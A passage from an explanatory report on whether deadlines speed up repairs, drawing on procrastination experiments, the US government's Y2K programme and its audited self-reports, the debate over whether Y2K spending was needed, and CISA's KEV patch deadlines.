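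Reminders helped a lot in Taubinsky's experiment, but the participants were in a different position from network operators. They had been invited to take a survey, and many evidently meant to take it. A network operator who ignores a warning may never have seen it, or may have decided that the repair isn't worth the trouble, and another copy of the same email won't help much in either case.

A deadline with a penalty could change the mind of an operator who has decided against the repair, but it can't help if the operator never received the message. A regulator that keeps an up-to-date list of the people responsible for each system has dealt with that problem before it sets any deadline, so the list may account for some of a deadline programme's success.

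### From individuals to organisations

Researchers did not randomly assign repair deadlines to organisations in any of these experiments. The deadline experiments gave small tasks to individuals, while the security experiments involved real flaws but no deadlines. Any claim that a deadline caused an organisation's repairs therefore needs other evidence, usually a comparison between organisations that may also differ in other ways.

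A trial that filled this gap would be fairly simple to design. CISA could pick a moderately serious flaw, randomly give half the federal agencies 14 days to fix it and the other half 30, and then scan the machines itself on days 14, 30 and 60. The scan on day 60 would show whether the shorter deadline led to more repairs or only to earlier ones. It would be hard to justify doing this with a flaw that attackers were already using, but most flaws are less urgent. Researchers have already compared kinds of pressure in this way. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) compared three groups among 1,688 customers of an internet provider, which quarantined one group until they fixed a flaw, only emailed another and took no action for the third.

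The experiments give decent evidence that individuals work just before a deadline, but weak evidence that a deadline gets more work done. Organisations also face obstacles that a student with a word list doesn't. A hospital's security manager may need money, a supplier and a night when the system can go offline. A deadline two years away might help mainly by making the finance department more willing to pay, which no experiment on a one-hour task could detect. It might equally do nothing, because engineers who are already fully occupied can meet it only by dropping other repairs.

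The experimenters also checked the work themselves, so students could not collect $15 just by saying they had sorted a list. The students also had little reason to expect a postponement. In real programmes, deadlines could encourage people to file false reports or put off work in the hope of a postponement, and these results would not show it.

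## What the records of the Y2K programme show

The US government's Y2K programme had a deadline, 1 January 2000, that could not be postponed. False reports were still common, and auditors caught many of them, but most of the repairs seem to have actually been made by the end of 1999. It is harder to say how much the deadline contributed, because agencies also had extra money, outside auditors and much attention from Congress.

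### The fault and two ways to repair it

Suppose a pension office's computer works out a claimant's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year, and stores only the last two digits of each. For someone born in 1934, the sum in 1999 is

$$99 - 34 = 65,$$

and the pension starts. A year later it is

$$00 - 34 = -34.$$

The program might reject the claim because the age is negative, or drop the minus sign and treat the pensioner as a 34-year-old. The same error could affect anything a computer calculates from two dates, such as the interest on a loan. Some programmers had also made a mistake about leap years, so their programs rejected 29 February 2000. Years ending in 00 usually aren't leap years, but 2000 was one because it is divisible by 400.

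The more thorough repair was to expand the year to four digits. The sum becomes 2000 − 1934 = 66, which is right. But engineers had to convert every stored record and change every program, screen and form that used the date. Any other organisation that received the data had to change its programs too, or convert the dates as they arrived.

The quicker repair, called windowing, kept the two-digit years and added a rule for inferring the century. Programmers picked a pivot year, say 30. The program then read 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999, and 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. So 34 becomes 1934, 00 becomes 2000, and the claimant is 66 again. But a window covers only 100 years, so the same program would read a birth year of 1928 as 2028. Windowing also fails when the calendar reaches the pivot year, so some of these repairs later stopped working.

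Two teams could each repair their own system correctly and still break the connection between the two. At Oak Ridge, a US nuclear site, one part of the software for tracking nuclear material began labelling files with four-digit years after the rollover, but the program that transferred the files expected two digits. Willemssen (2000), in *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, reports that staff found the fault in a test that weekend and moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected it.

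### The federal programme, step by step

In February 1997 the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress and is now the Government Accountability Office, put Y2K on its list of high-risk problems. It also published a guide that divided the work into five phases, which Willemssen (1999), in *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, listed for a congressional committee:

1. Awareness: managers learn about the problem and organise a response.
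2. Assessment: staff list their systems and decide which matter most.
3. Renovation: programmers correct the faulty systems, or replace or retire them.
4. Validation: staff test the results.
5. Implementation: staff put the tested systems into service.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) ordered the major agencies to report every quarter, starting on 15 May 1997, how many of their "mission-critical" systems had completed each phase. These were the systems the agencies needed to do their main work. In February 1998 President Clinton set up a council under John Koskinen to oversee the agencies and to press states, companies and other countries to act. OMB gave agencies until 31 March 1999 to finish all their mission-critical systems, which left nine months to deal with any that were late.

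The table shows the share of mission-critical systems that agencies reported as compliant, meaning ready for 2000. The figures up to March 1999 come from Willemssen's 1999 testimony, the October figure from his 2000 testimony, and the December figure from *Year 2000 Computing Challenge*, GAO's 2000 review of what the government had learned.

| Date | Reported as compliant |
|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% |
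| August 1997 | 19% |
| November 1997 | 27% |
| February 1998 | 35% |
| May 1998 | 40% |
| August 1998 | 50% |
| November 1998 | 61% |
| February 1999 | 79% |
| March 1999 | 92% |
| October 1999 | 99% |
| December 1999 | 99.9% |

The share rose by about 3 points a month between August 1997 and November 1998, and then by about 8 points a month until the March deadline. The faster rise looks like the students' rush just before their deadlines, but steady work could also have produced it, because testing comes near the end of any repair and a large programme that started late would finish most of its systems late. Some managers may also have reported systems as finished before they were, to meet the deadline.

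Eleven agencies missed the March deadline, and their late systems included important ones, such as those that contractors used to process claims for Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had 52 unfinished mission-critical systems, including ten that it considered among the greatest risks to air traffic if repairs slipped. The 92% of systems that were finished may therefore have represented well under 92% of the work.

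An agency had little to gain from counting on OMB to extend the March deadline, since an extension would have given it at most nine more months.

From March 1999, officials paid more attention to whole services. A food stamp payment, for example, might depend on a federal agency, a state government and a bank, and a fault at any of them could stop it. OMB named 42 high-impact programmes (later 43) and made one agency responsible for each. The agency had to find out whether its partners had adequate plans and help any that did not.

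Agencies also ran end-to-end tests, in which staff check that a chain of connected systems can complete a whole task. Lieberman (1999), the Defense Department's head of audit, told Congress in *The Year 2000 Technology Challenge at the Department of Defense* that the department planned more than 76 of these tests, involving over 600 mission-critical systems, and about 31 trials by military commands around the world. He warned that a test that found no faults might not have been rigorous. He considered finding unrepaired code a success, though many commanders were used to aiming for perfect scores.

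Finally, OMB required contingency plans, a form of mitigation that set out how staff would keep a service going if its computers failed anyway. Many agencies were slow to write them. The DoD Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999) covers 43 audits and inspections from the winter of 1998–99. Auditors found problems with contingency planning in 23 of them, including 16 where there was no plan at all.

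### Checking the figures

The agencies reported the percentages themselves. In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, which compared self-reporting to letting students grade their own tests. The report found that self-reporting had produced unreliable assessments of most industries, and noted that it had also become the standard method in government.

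In June 1998 the Defense Department's Inspector General published an audit showing that the department's Y2K certifications could be unreliable. The department had said in November 1997 that 430 mission-critical systems were compliant. According to Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998), the auditors found that only 25% of the certified systems were compliant, but according to Route Fifty, staff had tested only 25% before certifying them. Route Fifty's version seems more likely, since auditors can tell from the files whether anyone tested a system, but not whether it works. If so, about three-quarters of the systems were certified without testing, though many of them may have been compliant.

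Officials gave Nextgov several explanations. Lieberman said many managers didn't know "compliant" meant tested. He also said staff had treated the exercise as "a reporting drill" and thought nobody would care about the numbers. Bill Curtis, who ran the department's Y2K work, said the pressure from the top to meet its December 1998 target was so strong that managers were afraid to report any later date, "because we 'shot' the messengers". At least in Curtis's account, the deadline directly caused false reports.

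Some systems were certified before they were ready, but became ready later. On 31 October 1997 the Naval Sea Systems Command used a one-page checklist to certify a system that controls submarines' weapons. According to the DoD Inspector General's *Year 2000 Status of the Combat Control System Mark 2* (1999), the checklist stated that staff had checked every connection to other systems and confirmed that it worked. But a year later, a test plan listed date problems in three of the connected systems. Engineers then tested the weapons system twice in a laboratory and once on a ship, with the clocks set forward, and the auditors accepted that it was ready.

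The auditors were still worried about 127 other systems that the same command had certified. The Navy's chief information officer replied that its extensive testing made recertification unnecessary, but the auditors did not accept this.

Other certificates were wrong. The Department of Health and Human Services reported that 54 systems run by Medicare contractors were compliant at the end of 1998. Willemssen told Congress that none was ready, citing serious problems found by an independent contractor. Nextgov's *Navy Fleet Hospitals face Y2K risk* (1999) reports that, as late as December 1999, auditors found that a Navy office had wrongly certified that no medical device in its ten deployable hospitals would have date problems. The government's figure reached 99.9% that month, although it may not have included those devices.

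Stuart Umpleby, who studied Y2K at George Washington University, describes another way to inflate the figures. A consultant reported that a middle manager with ten faulty systems would often sign a contract for the repair of six and then tell his superior that six were "done". The superior then believed that the work was 60% complete when nobody had started it. Umpleby is repeating one consultant's account, so we can't judge from it how common the practice was. He adds that many consultants heard more pessimistic assessments the further down an organisation they went, which suggests that managers at several levels were making the reports more favourable as they passed them up.

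The Defense Department's percentages also rose because its list of systems kept getting shorter. Between August 1998 and February 1999, the number of mission-critical systems on the list fell from 2,965 to 2,306, while the number certified rose from 1,236 to 1,670. The certified share rose from 42% to 72%. On the original list it would have reached 56%, so about half of the improvement came from the shorter list. Some of that half may have been genuine, if the department had retired faulty systems. But GAO had found in 1998 that the department had no clear definition of a system, so its branches counted in different ways and the inventory kept changing.

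Even when officials reported honestly, the percentage of systems fixed could depend on what counted as a fix. Garamone reported that in October 1998 the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, said the department would have fixes in place for 95% of its mission-critical systems by the end of the year. By the following February it had certified only 72%, but it had also corrected 388 systems that it was still testing or putting into service. Including those systems, and excluding 144 that it planned to replace or retire, brings the figure to 95%. Hamre could therefore claim to have met his target, though nobody yet knew whether all those corrections worked.

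Auditors looked for trouble where they expected it, so these cases probably exaggerate the average error and don't show that most reports were false. GAO concluded that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had effective controls to keep its progress reports accurate. Auditors also found that managers of 14 mid-sized Defense computer systems had reported their status correctly, mainly because a single manager was responsible for all the main parts of each system.

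The reports seem to have become more accurate over time. Auditors found reporting problems in 79 of the 142 Defense audits and inspections up to early December 1998, compared with 10 of the 43 from that winter. The inspector general cautioned against comparing the two sets because the audits covered different things. But after the June 1998 audit embarrassed the department, it began requiring two certifications for each system, and Congress ordered the inspector general to audit a selection of certified systems.

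Independent checks often relied on paperwork too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (1999) picked important systems that its department had called compliant and reviewed their test plans and results. Such a review would have been more likely than a checklist to catch a poor test, but it still depended on the manager's records.

### What companies disclosed

Companies had even more reason to hide bad news. The Securities and Exchange Commission required publicly traded companies to disclose how ready they were for 2000. The Senate committee found that they were still reluctant to admit poor progress and that, with few exceptions, their disclosures were poor. Companies mostly blamed fear of lawsuits and of losing ground to competitors. An executive who wrote that half the company's systems were unready would have given evidence to anyone who later sued over a failure.

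Congress tried to remove this obstacle in October 1998 with a law that gave limited protection to statements about Y2K made in good faith. GAO reports that Koskinen's council believed the law led companies to share more about particular products and fixes. For example, large telephone companies offered information to smaller ones. But four months after the law passed, the senators still thought disclosure was poor. Telling another company how to fix a product is also much easier than telling shareholders that the work is behind schedule.

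The Senate committee thought that insurance, investment services and banking, all heavily regulated, were furthest ahead, and that health care, farming and construction were lagging. Federal regulators had rated the Y2K work of 95% of banks and credit unions as satisfactory. Outside scrutiny may well have helped, but financial companies also had more money than most and an obvious interest in calculating dates correctly.

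### What still failed

Probably the most serious Y2K failure in a federal system began at midnight Greenwich Mean Time on 1 January 2000, when the Defense Department lost the ability to process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems. The fault was in a ground station. GAO reports that the department switched to backup procedures, which met its most urgent needs but at less than the normal level of activity, and restored full service on 3 January.

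Medicare's problems came from outside the government. By the middle of February, its contractors had received at least 50,475 claims with treatment dates in 1900 or 2099. The claims came from 872 senders, mostly health care providers who had not updated their systems. Contractors returned the claims for correction. A fault at a bank also delayed at least $50 million in Medicare payments by a day, even though contractors sent the transactions on diskettes by overnight post.

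An FAA system that warns of dangerous winds near airports failed at eight sites, and one site took 2 hours and 12 minutes to recover. The system had no backup, so the failure could have affected flights in bad weather. Police on the Navajo reservation lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and used a manual process until staff repaired them. Guam hadn't replaced the computers for several welfare programmes in time, so its staff processed the payments by hand. On the leap day, Louisiana's system for checking eligibility for Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poorer Americans, was down for about ten hours because it rejected the date.

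In the private sector, more than 7,000 small merchants charged customers' credit cards repeatedly, producing over 470,000 duplicate transactions. Their software supplier said it had told them in February 1999 to upgrade. After the failure, the card companies refused to settle payments for these merchants until they upgraded, and by 19 January more than 5,800 had fixed their systems. Thousands of merchants were therefore still unprepared ten months after the warning, but most acted within three weeks once they could not get paid. Customer complaints must have helped as well, and some merchants may never have read the warning.

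Officials learned of failures much as they had learned of repairs, by asking the people responsible. Federal agencies, states and some industries filed reports with a government centre twice a day during the rollover, but the centre asked mainly about problems that reduced a service. The government couldn't force companies to report, and Koskinen said on 3 January that some probably had computer glitches they weren't reporting. A failure that stopped flights or cut off power would have been hard to hide, so the record is probably fairly complete for large failures but poor for small ones.

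The quiet rollover doesn't prove that 99.9% of the systems were free of the fault. Staff used the weekend, when most offices were closed, to test their systems and fix what had broken before anyone needed it. Umpleby adds that many owners switched equipment off for the rollover, because some of it was vulnerable only at that moment, and that the fault proved less serious than expected in machines with built-in chips. But if three-quarters of the certified systems had remained as the auditors found them in 1997, many more federal services should have had trouble in January, unless the fault was mostly harmless. Judging whether the spending was necessary requires looking at what happened to those who did less.

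### What GAO credited besides the date

In its September 2000 review, GAO gave much of the credit to people who pressed agencies to act. Congressional committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and a House subcommittee graded agencies on report cards. The Department of Energy said such visible measures got its senior managers' attention. GAO also praised Koskinen's council and OMB for coordinating the work, and thought standard guidance made agencies easier to compare.

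Agencies also got more money and staff. Umpleby reports that the official estimate of the government's costs rose from $2.3 billion in 1997 to about $10 billion by late 1999. Agencies could rehire retired federal workers without the usual cut in their pay or military pensions, and could exceed the normal limits on overtime pay. They could also offer programmers up to 10% extra to stay, or 25% with special approval. The Treasury said that a staff shortage had been a major obstacle at the tax service, which overcame it largely through such incentives.

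Within agencies, GAO credited attention from senior managers, complete inventories, better testing, contingency planning, and independent reviews by auditors and outside contractors. *Agencies analyze Y2K efforts to raise IT savvy* (Dorobek, 2000) quotes Leon Kappelman, a business professor, who listed inventories, control over software changes and proper testing among the things agencies "should have been doing all along".

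GAO's evidence for this list is weaker than its evidence on the failures. It brought together 22 people from government and business, many of whom had worked on the programme, and collected lessons from nine agencies without checking their validity. GAO had also taken part in the programme, producing more than 160 reports and testimonies and several of the guides that agencies followed. People who have worked hard on something that turned out well are likely to credit their work for the result. No group of agencies had the deadline without the hearings or the money, so GAO couldn't separate the deadline's effect from theirs.

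The timing also offers a little evidence that a fixed date alone did not produce prompt or honest work. The date was the same in 1997 as in 1999, but in 1997 the government was moving slowly and many Defense certificates were unsupported. Lieberman thought the turning point at Defense came in August 1998, when the secretary of defence declared progress insufficient and made commanders and senior managers, as well as computer specialists, responsible for it.

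The department's own count doesn't clearly support him. The number of certified systems rose by 530 in the six months before August and by only 434 in the six months after. But managers had to do more to certify a system after the audit scandal, so the 434 later certificates may well represent more repairs than the 530 earlier ones. The deadline was also getting closer, which would have made people work faster even without new orders.

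Pressure from above brought money and the attention of senior managers, but it probably also frightened people into falsely claiming to be on schedule, as Curtis thought. Auditors reduced the harm by making false claims riskier and showing officials where to send help. OMB's quarterly reports would have been much less useful without the auditors.

The rollover was also a check on everyone's reports. A system with a serious date fault was likely to fail in January 2000 whatever its certificate said, and the manager who had signed the certificate would have had to explain why. So a manager who certified an untested system in 1997 still had a strong reason to get it repaired over the next two years, as eventually happened with the submarine system. A manager who falsely reports fixing an ordinary software flaw may never have to explain anything, because hackers may never find the flaw.

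## Whether the Y2K repairs were needed: countries and firms that did less

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the repairs, but some countries and many small firms did much less than the US government and had few serious failures. This is decent evidence that a late starter could get by with cheap repairs, and that many small firms could wait to fix faults until they appeared. It is much weaker evidence that the world could have done without the repairs, because the late starters benefited from work that others had already paid for.

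Comparing countries that made more Y2K repairs with countries that made fewer is an imperfect test of whether the repairs were needed, because the two groups weren't chosen at random. Countries that relied heavily on computers tended to start first, so those that waited probably had less to lose. Repairs in one country could also protect another. Suppose a British hospital presses the maker of a blood analyser for a fix, and the maker sends it to every customer, including an Italian hospital that never worried about Y2K. A researcher would count the Italian hospital as one that did nothing and came to no harm, even though its analyser had been repaired.

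### The case that most of the money was wasted

*The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) argues in detail that most of the money spent on repairs was wasted, though it accepts that they prevented some minor problems. Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, had already criticised the panic in newspaper articles in 1999. For most systems he would have preferred "fix on failure", which means waiting for a fault to appear and then repairing it. He would have made an exception for a few critical systems that have to run continuously, such as an aircraft's navigation.

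Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. A British group called Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did Eastern European countries, which he says had almost ignored the problem. Small businesses and schools that hadn't prepared reopened in January with few or no problems.

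Quiggin also argues that officials could have predicted this. Many organisations' financial year 2000 began during 1999, so their accounting systems had to handle the new year months early, and nobody reported a critical system failure. Gartner, a consultancy that sold Y2K advice, expected 35% of failures to come in 1999, 10% on 1 January and 55% over the rest of 2000, according to Quiggin (2004), an earlier version of the article. By those proportions, 2000 should have had about twice as many failures as 1999, so if there were none in 1999, there should have been none in 2000.

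This arithmetic is too simple. If failures were independent and the expected number of critical ones in 1999 was three, there was still a 5% chance of seeing none, and Gartner's proportions would then imply five or six more later. Quiggin notes that some of the organisations were poorly prepared, which supports his argument. But many others had repaired their accounting systems in time, and accounting systems are weak evidence about the controllers in a factory or power station.

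He adds that leap years must have caused date errors for decades, and that the lack of publicity suggests they were minor. Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, gives a counterexample. On the last day of 1996, the 366th of a leap year, control software at an Australasian aluminium plant subtracted the day number from 366 and got zero, which it could not handle. The plant shut down, which damaged equipment and delayed production.

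### What Cambridge University found

Three weeks before the rollover, Anderson (1999) reached a view similar to Quiggin's in *The Millennium Bug* by looking at individual systems. He taught computer security at Cambridge University and sat on its Y2K committee. The university had some 7,000 staff in more than 150 departments, institutes and colleges, which he treated as a broad sample of small and medium-sized enterprises. For example, the colleges did much the same work as hotels, and some of the medical staff treated patients.

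After a seminar in July 1998, the departments listed their systems and marked the critical ones. They then tested each system or, where that was impossible or risky, asked the supplier about it. Most systems were fine. Anderson sorted the rest into five groups:

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone could fix it by resetting the date in January | Most of the faulty PCs |
| The users thought it didn't matter | A heart monitor that would put the wrong date on its tape |
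| It would inconvenience only the researchers who built the system | Home-made scientific instruments |
| The system would have failed, but the supplier had delivered a patch | Major equipment such as NMR scanners |
| The system would fail and nobody could patch it, so the university replaced it | Radiation counters, three intruder alarms |

None of the replaced systems would have caused a catastrophe if the university had missed the fault. If an electronic door lock failed, for instance, staff could fit a metal one in half an hour. The central accounting system was the most worrying, because its replacement had run late. Programmers patched the old one, and departments whose own systems were still faulty could run two copies for a while, one for orders from 1999 and one for orders from 2000.

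Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that the small business owner who ignored the bug was probably acting rationally. In 1996 he had bought a secluded country house with a well, partly because he feared the bug would cause chaos, but by December 1999 the well had broken and he hadn't got round to fixing it.

The mistakes in the returns mostly exaggerated the problem. Some departments asked to replace PCs that others planned only to reset, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom. The larger weakness is that the university could have safely done nothing only because its suppliers had already patched all the major equipment affected. Anderson thought they had done so because they feared lawsuits. The university could also have sent its students home and moved a term's teaching to the summer, whereas a bank can't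 close for two months. Anderson still thought that a large bank might fail.

### How the late starters got by

Some of the laggards did more than Quiggin's account suggests. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a UN-backed body that coordinated national programmes, compared 50 countries' spending per telephone line. It used telephone lines as a stand-in for automated systems, which had not been reliably counted. Spending ranged from $2 a line in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. Thomas reports that, by this measure, the United States spent about $195 and Italy $97.

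But these figures cover only 1999, when many American organisations had already done most of their work. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, quotes the research firm IDC's estimate that total American spending was $134 billion. That comes to about $780 a line, or eight times Italy's figure if Italy spent almost nothing before 1999. Italy therefore did some repair work, but much less than the United States.

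Late repairs were also cheap. In 1996, experts estimated that repairing a business program cost $1 to $2 per line of code, and they expected the cost to pass $4 by 1998 as programmers became scarce. According to the Center, it instead fell to a few cents because automatic tools became very good at fixing the code. Early starters had also tested power stations, telephone systems and lifts and found serious risks in only a few situations, so late starters could skip most of that testing. The Senate committee thought that outsiders had underestimated how much work was done in the last two months of 1999 and how hard multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare.

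Quiggin objects that if owners needed to check vast numbers of individual devices, as officials had claimed, other people's experience shouldn't have helped much. But when a thousand hospitals own the same model of scanner, one careful test can serve them all. He also asks why Australia didn't wait and copy others too. Waiting might well have been the cheapest choice for Australia, but it could work only if some other countries had done the work first.

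Officials also argued that less computerised economies had fewer linked systems through which failures could spread. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that countries with a lot of old mainframe software should have had the most trouble. The officials' argument dates from before the rollover, when E-Commerce Times reported the Center's forecast that the errors would do only moderate harm, partly because most infrastructure made limited use of digital controls.

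### Failures that nobody reported

The number of failures that countries reported is a poor guide to how many they had, so comparing the totals shows almost nothing about whether preparation worked. The Senate committee found that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, reported no incidents to the International Y2K Cooperation Center, although reliable news services had described many there. The Center's *IY2KCC Summary Report on Y2K Glitches Experienced Worldwide* (2000) lists 87 reported failures for Sweden, which had spent the most per telephone line, and 47 for Japan. Both countries had unusually thorough reporting systems.

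Quiggin argues that unreported failures show most companies didn't need to search for Y2K faults in advance. US officials cited surveys in which over 70% of companies had already experienced such faults before the rollover, and the public had noticed almost none of them. He reasons that companies could fix the faults before anyone noticed.

Waiting to repair a fault until it appears works only if the owner notices it. Thomas describes a laboratory system in nine British hospitals that began miscalculating pregnant women's dates of birth in January 2000. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fixing the software then did not help the women who had already received wrong results.

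Large organisations had also found serious faults by testing. Thomas lists several:

- In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000, and they shut the reactor down.
- Britain's Ministry of Defence found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired.
- The US Coast Guard found errors that would have caused ships to lose steering.
- The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that about 10% used dates. Some 4% of those had a fault, which is only three or so machines, but Kraft would have had to stop a production line if its controller failed.

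Thomas had led the consultancy Deloitte's international Y2K services, so he had a professional interest in showing that the work mattered, but several of these faults would clearly have been dangerous. Quiggin could reply that he too would have repaired critical systems in advance. The disagreement is then about how many systems were critical and how much searching it took to find them. Kraft had to check hundreds of controllers to find three faulty ones, and a hospital manager might easily have left the laboratory software off a list of critical systems.

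### What the comparison can test

The late starters' experience is strong evidence against the prediction that any unprepared country would collapse. But it can't show what would have happened if every country had done as little as Italy, because far fewer customers would then have been demanding fixes from suppliers.

Custom-built software offers a better test, since a patch for someone else's product can't repair it. The Center's list includes several such systems that their owners had not repaired in time:

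- Zambia's government ministries used a financial package written in-house. In January their computers took the year to be 1983, and the ministries had yet to process that month's accounts when the list came out in February.
- A Venezuelan aluminium plant had a custom-made temperature monitor that failed, so staff ran the plant manually.
- A small government department in Zimbabwe went over to manual work when its custom-made system crashed.

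In these cases the fault was real, and the owners coped with it, though it took them some time and trouble. A power station in Kazakhstan that could not afford to replace its computers was in a similar position, and its staff had to control 250 devices by hand at every power unit. But the list covers only reported failures, so we can't tell from it how many unrepaired systems kept working.

### Did the deadline cause the work?

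Every country faced the same date, so comparing countries can't isolate the deadline's effect. But a fixed deadline doesn't make everyone start early, since Italy's official Y2K body first met with less than a year to go.

Other pressures help explain who started sooner. Quiggin points to blame and lawsuits. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if he was right and be blamed if a system failed, while one who repaired everything could claim credit for a quiet New Year. The risk of being sued was greatest in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which also made the most systematic efforts. Thomas adds that by 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get critical systems certified so that the auditors could approve their accounts. A year after the banks' first deadline, Visa prepared monthly charges for those that still had trouble with cards expiring in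 2000. All these pressures would have been much weaker without a known date for the failures.

Some of the work the date caused was only paperwork. Anderson complains that hospitals all over Britain had to write to the same equipment suppliers, whose replies were so carefully worded by lawyers that they contained no promises. Thomas saw suppliers try to sell replacements by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock. Certificates could also be wrong. A hospital in Sri Lanka had a certificate for a heart monitor bought in 1996, but the machine's date changed to 1994 at the rollover. When staff set it to 2000, it showed 2094, and they could no longer use the part that analysed the recordings.

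Some of the real repairs would have happened later anyway. The US Commerce Department thought part of the spending went on new software and equipment that organisations would eventually have bought.

### Did the work remove the fault?

The tests suggest that many repairs removed the fault, but some only postponed it. The Senate committee reported that most fixes outside the United States were temporary clock rollbacks, in which the owner set a computer's date to an earlier year. This kept the machine running and let the owner claim it was compliant, but the program still couldn't handle the year 2000.

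Other repairs caused new faults. In Milwaukee, a telephone company updated its directory software for Y2K and introduced so many errors into the government listings that it had to reprint them. Thomas also blames a botched Y2K fix for the Pentagon's loss of satellite intelligence at the rollover.

Windowing, the cheaper repair that kept two-digit years, would eventually stop working, as the Senate committee warned in February 2000. One common version used 20 as its pivot year, according to a programmer quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Y2K20?* (2020), so a system with this repair would go back to 1920 at the start of 2020.

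In January 2020, thousands of cash registers made by the Polish company Novitus could not print receipts because of a fault in their clocks. *The Pull of the Present* (2020) attributes this to windowing by the programmers who had fixed the original Y2K fault. In New York, parking meters stopped taking card payments. *Y2K-Type Bug Hits New York City And Various Businesses* (Steinberg, 2020) reports that city staff had to visit all 14,000 meters to fix them.

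Not all of the 2020 failures were caused by old Y2K repairs expiring. The meters' payment software had an end date of 1 January 2020 that the manufacturer never changed, and Sophos' *Is the Y2K bug alive after all* (2020) cautions that the cause may have had nothing to do with Y2K. Some of the other software that failed came out after 2000. A wrestling video game that crashed when the year changed had been released only the previous October (mxdwn, 2020), and Splunk, whose software had a similar fault, was founded in 2003. The cash registers are a more plausible example of an expired repair, though programmers may have copied the old shortcut into newer machines.

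Windowing was still a sensible repair for a system that its owner would retire before 2020. But the programmers who created the Y2K fault had made much the same assumption. Alan Greenspan, who wrote such programs in the 1960s and 1970s and later ran the Federal Reserve, told Congress that it had never occurred to them that the programs would last more than a few years.

### Was the work worth its cost?

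Cost estimates vary widely. The Senate committee collected several, and the Center estimated private spending worldwide. Quiggin suspects that the official Australian figure is too high.

| Spending | Estimate | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide | $500 billion | A *Newsweek* journalist |
| Worldwide | $320 billion | IDC |
| Worldwide, private sector only | $200 billion | The Center |
| United States | $150–225 billion | Gartner |
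| United States | $134 billion | IDC |
| United States | About $100 billion | Commerce Department |
| US federal government | $8.34 billion | Office of Management and Budget |
| Australia | A$12 billion | Australian government |

Thomas puts worldwide Y2K spending at $300 billion to $500 billion but admits that the evidence is poor. Nobody had agreed on which costs to count. The US Postal Service, for example, completely renovated its computer systems, and counting all of that spending as a Y2K cost would ignore the value of the new equipment. Many organisations also gained their first full inventory of their computers.

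The Senate committee judged that the spending was necessary, given what it knew in 1998 and early 1999. It is fair to judge a decision by what people knew when they made it. For example, a 10% chance of a $1 trillion loss justifies spending up to $100 billion to remove it, even if the loss would never have happened. But nobody had good figures for the probability or the loss, and some early estimates were badly wrong. In late 1998 experts projected that 2–3% of embedded chips, the small processors built into other equipment, would fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

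Almost everyone who has judged the programme had a stake in the answer. The committee and the Center had promoted the repairs, Thomas had sold them, and Quiggin had publicly predicted that they would prove unnecessary. Quiggin is probably right that much of the checking of minor systems cost more than it saved, and Anderson's survey supports him. The case for testing critical systems looks much stronger, because the tests found faults that could have killed people.

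Even if Quiggin is right about the waste, organisations would have struggled to avoid much of it by the time the evidence was clear. He argues that the case for waiting was decisive by mid-1999. IDC put American spending during 1999 at $34 billion, about a quarter of its estimate for the whole programme. If organisations spent that money evenly over the year, stopping all work at the end of June would have saved about an eighth of the total. To save most of the money, they would have had to choose "fix on failure" well before 1999, when they had much less evidence that it was safe.

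## How fast known software flaws are fixed under a deadline

Software security allows a rough comparison between owners with a deadline and owners without one, which the Y2K programme did not. Since November 2021 US federal civilian agencies have had to fix certain flaws by set dates, while companies running the same software have not. By 2024 the share of these flaws fixed on time was roughly 15 percentage points higher at the agencies than at the companies. But the agencies still missed many of the dates, and some of the difference probably has causes other than the deadlines.

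### The 2021 directive

CISA can issue binding operational directives that require civilian agencies to take security measures. These directives don't cover companies, state governments or national security systems. In November 2021, CISA issued BOD 22-01, which created the KEV catalogue and set a due date for each flaw in it.

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) gives three conditions for adding a flaw to the catalogue: the flaw has an official identification number, CISA has evidence that attackers have tried to use it against real targets, and owners have some way to fix it. CISA set these conditions because tens of thousands of new flaws appear every year, but attackers had been using less than 4% of all known flaws. By 2023 CISA was adding about 17 flaws a month.

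At first CISA generally gave agencies two weeks to fix recent flaws and six months to fix older ones. In early 2022 it switched mainly to three weeks, with one week for some urgent flaws. Agencies had to report their progress, but CISA did not penalise those that missed a date, SecurityWeek reports. The main risks of being late were therefore embarrassment and an attack.

### What an outside scan found

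Edwards works for Bitsight, a company that scans the internet for insecure systems. The study covered more than a million organisations worldwide and about a fifth of the flaws in the catalogue, those that Bitsight could detect from outside. Its great advantage over the Y2K figures is that it did not rely on owners' reports.

Bitsight's scans cover only machines that anyone can reach over the internet, and the company records the last time it detected a flaw as the repair date. Taking a machine offline would therefore look much the same in the data as installing the update.

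About 35% of the organisations had at least one listed flaw at some point in 2023. Half of the detected cases of listed flaws were gone within 174 days, compared with 621 days for flaws outside the catalogue. Edwards calculated these medians with a method from medical statistics that includes cases still open, which avoids the bias of counting only finished repairs.

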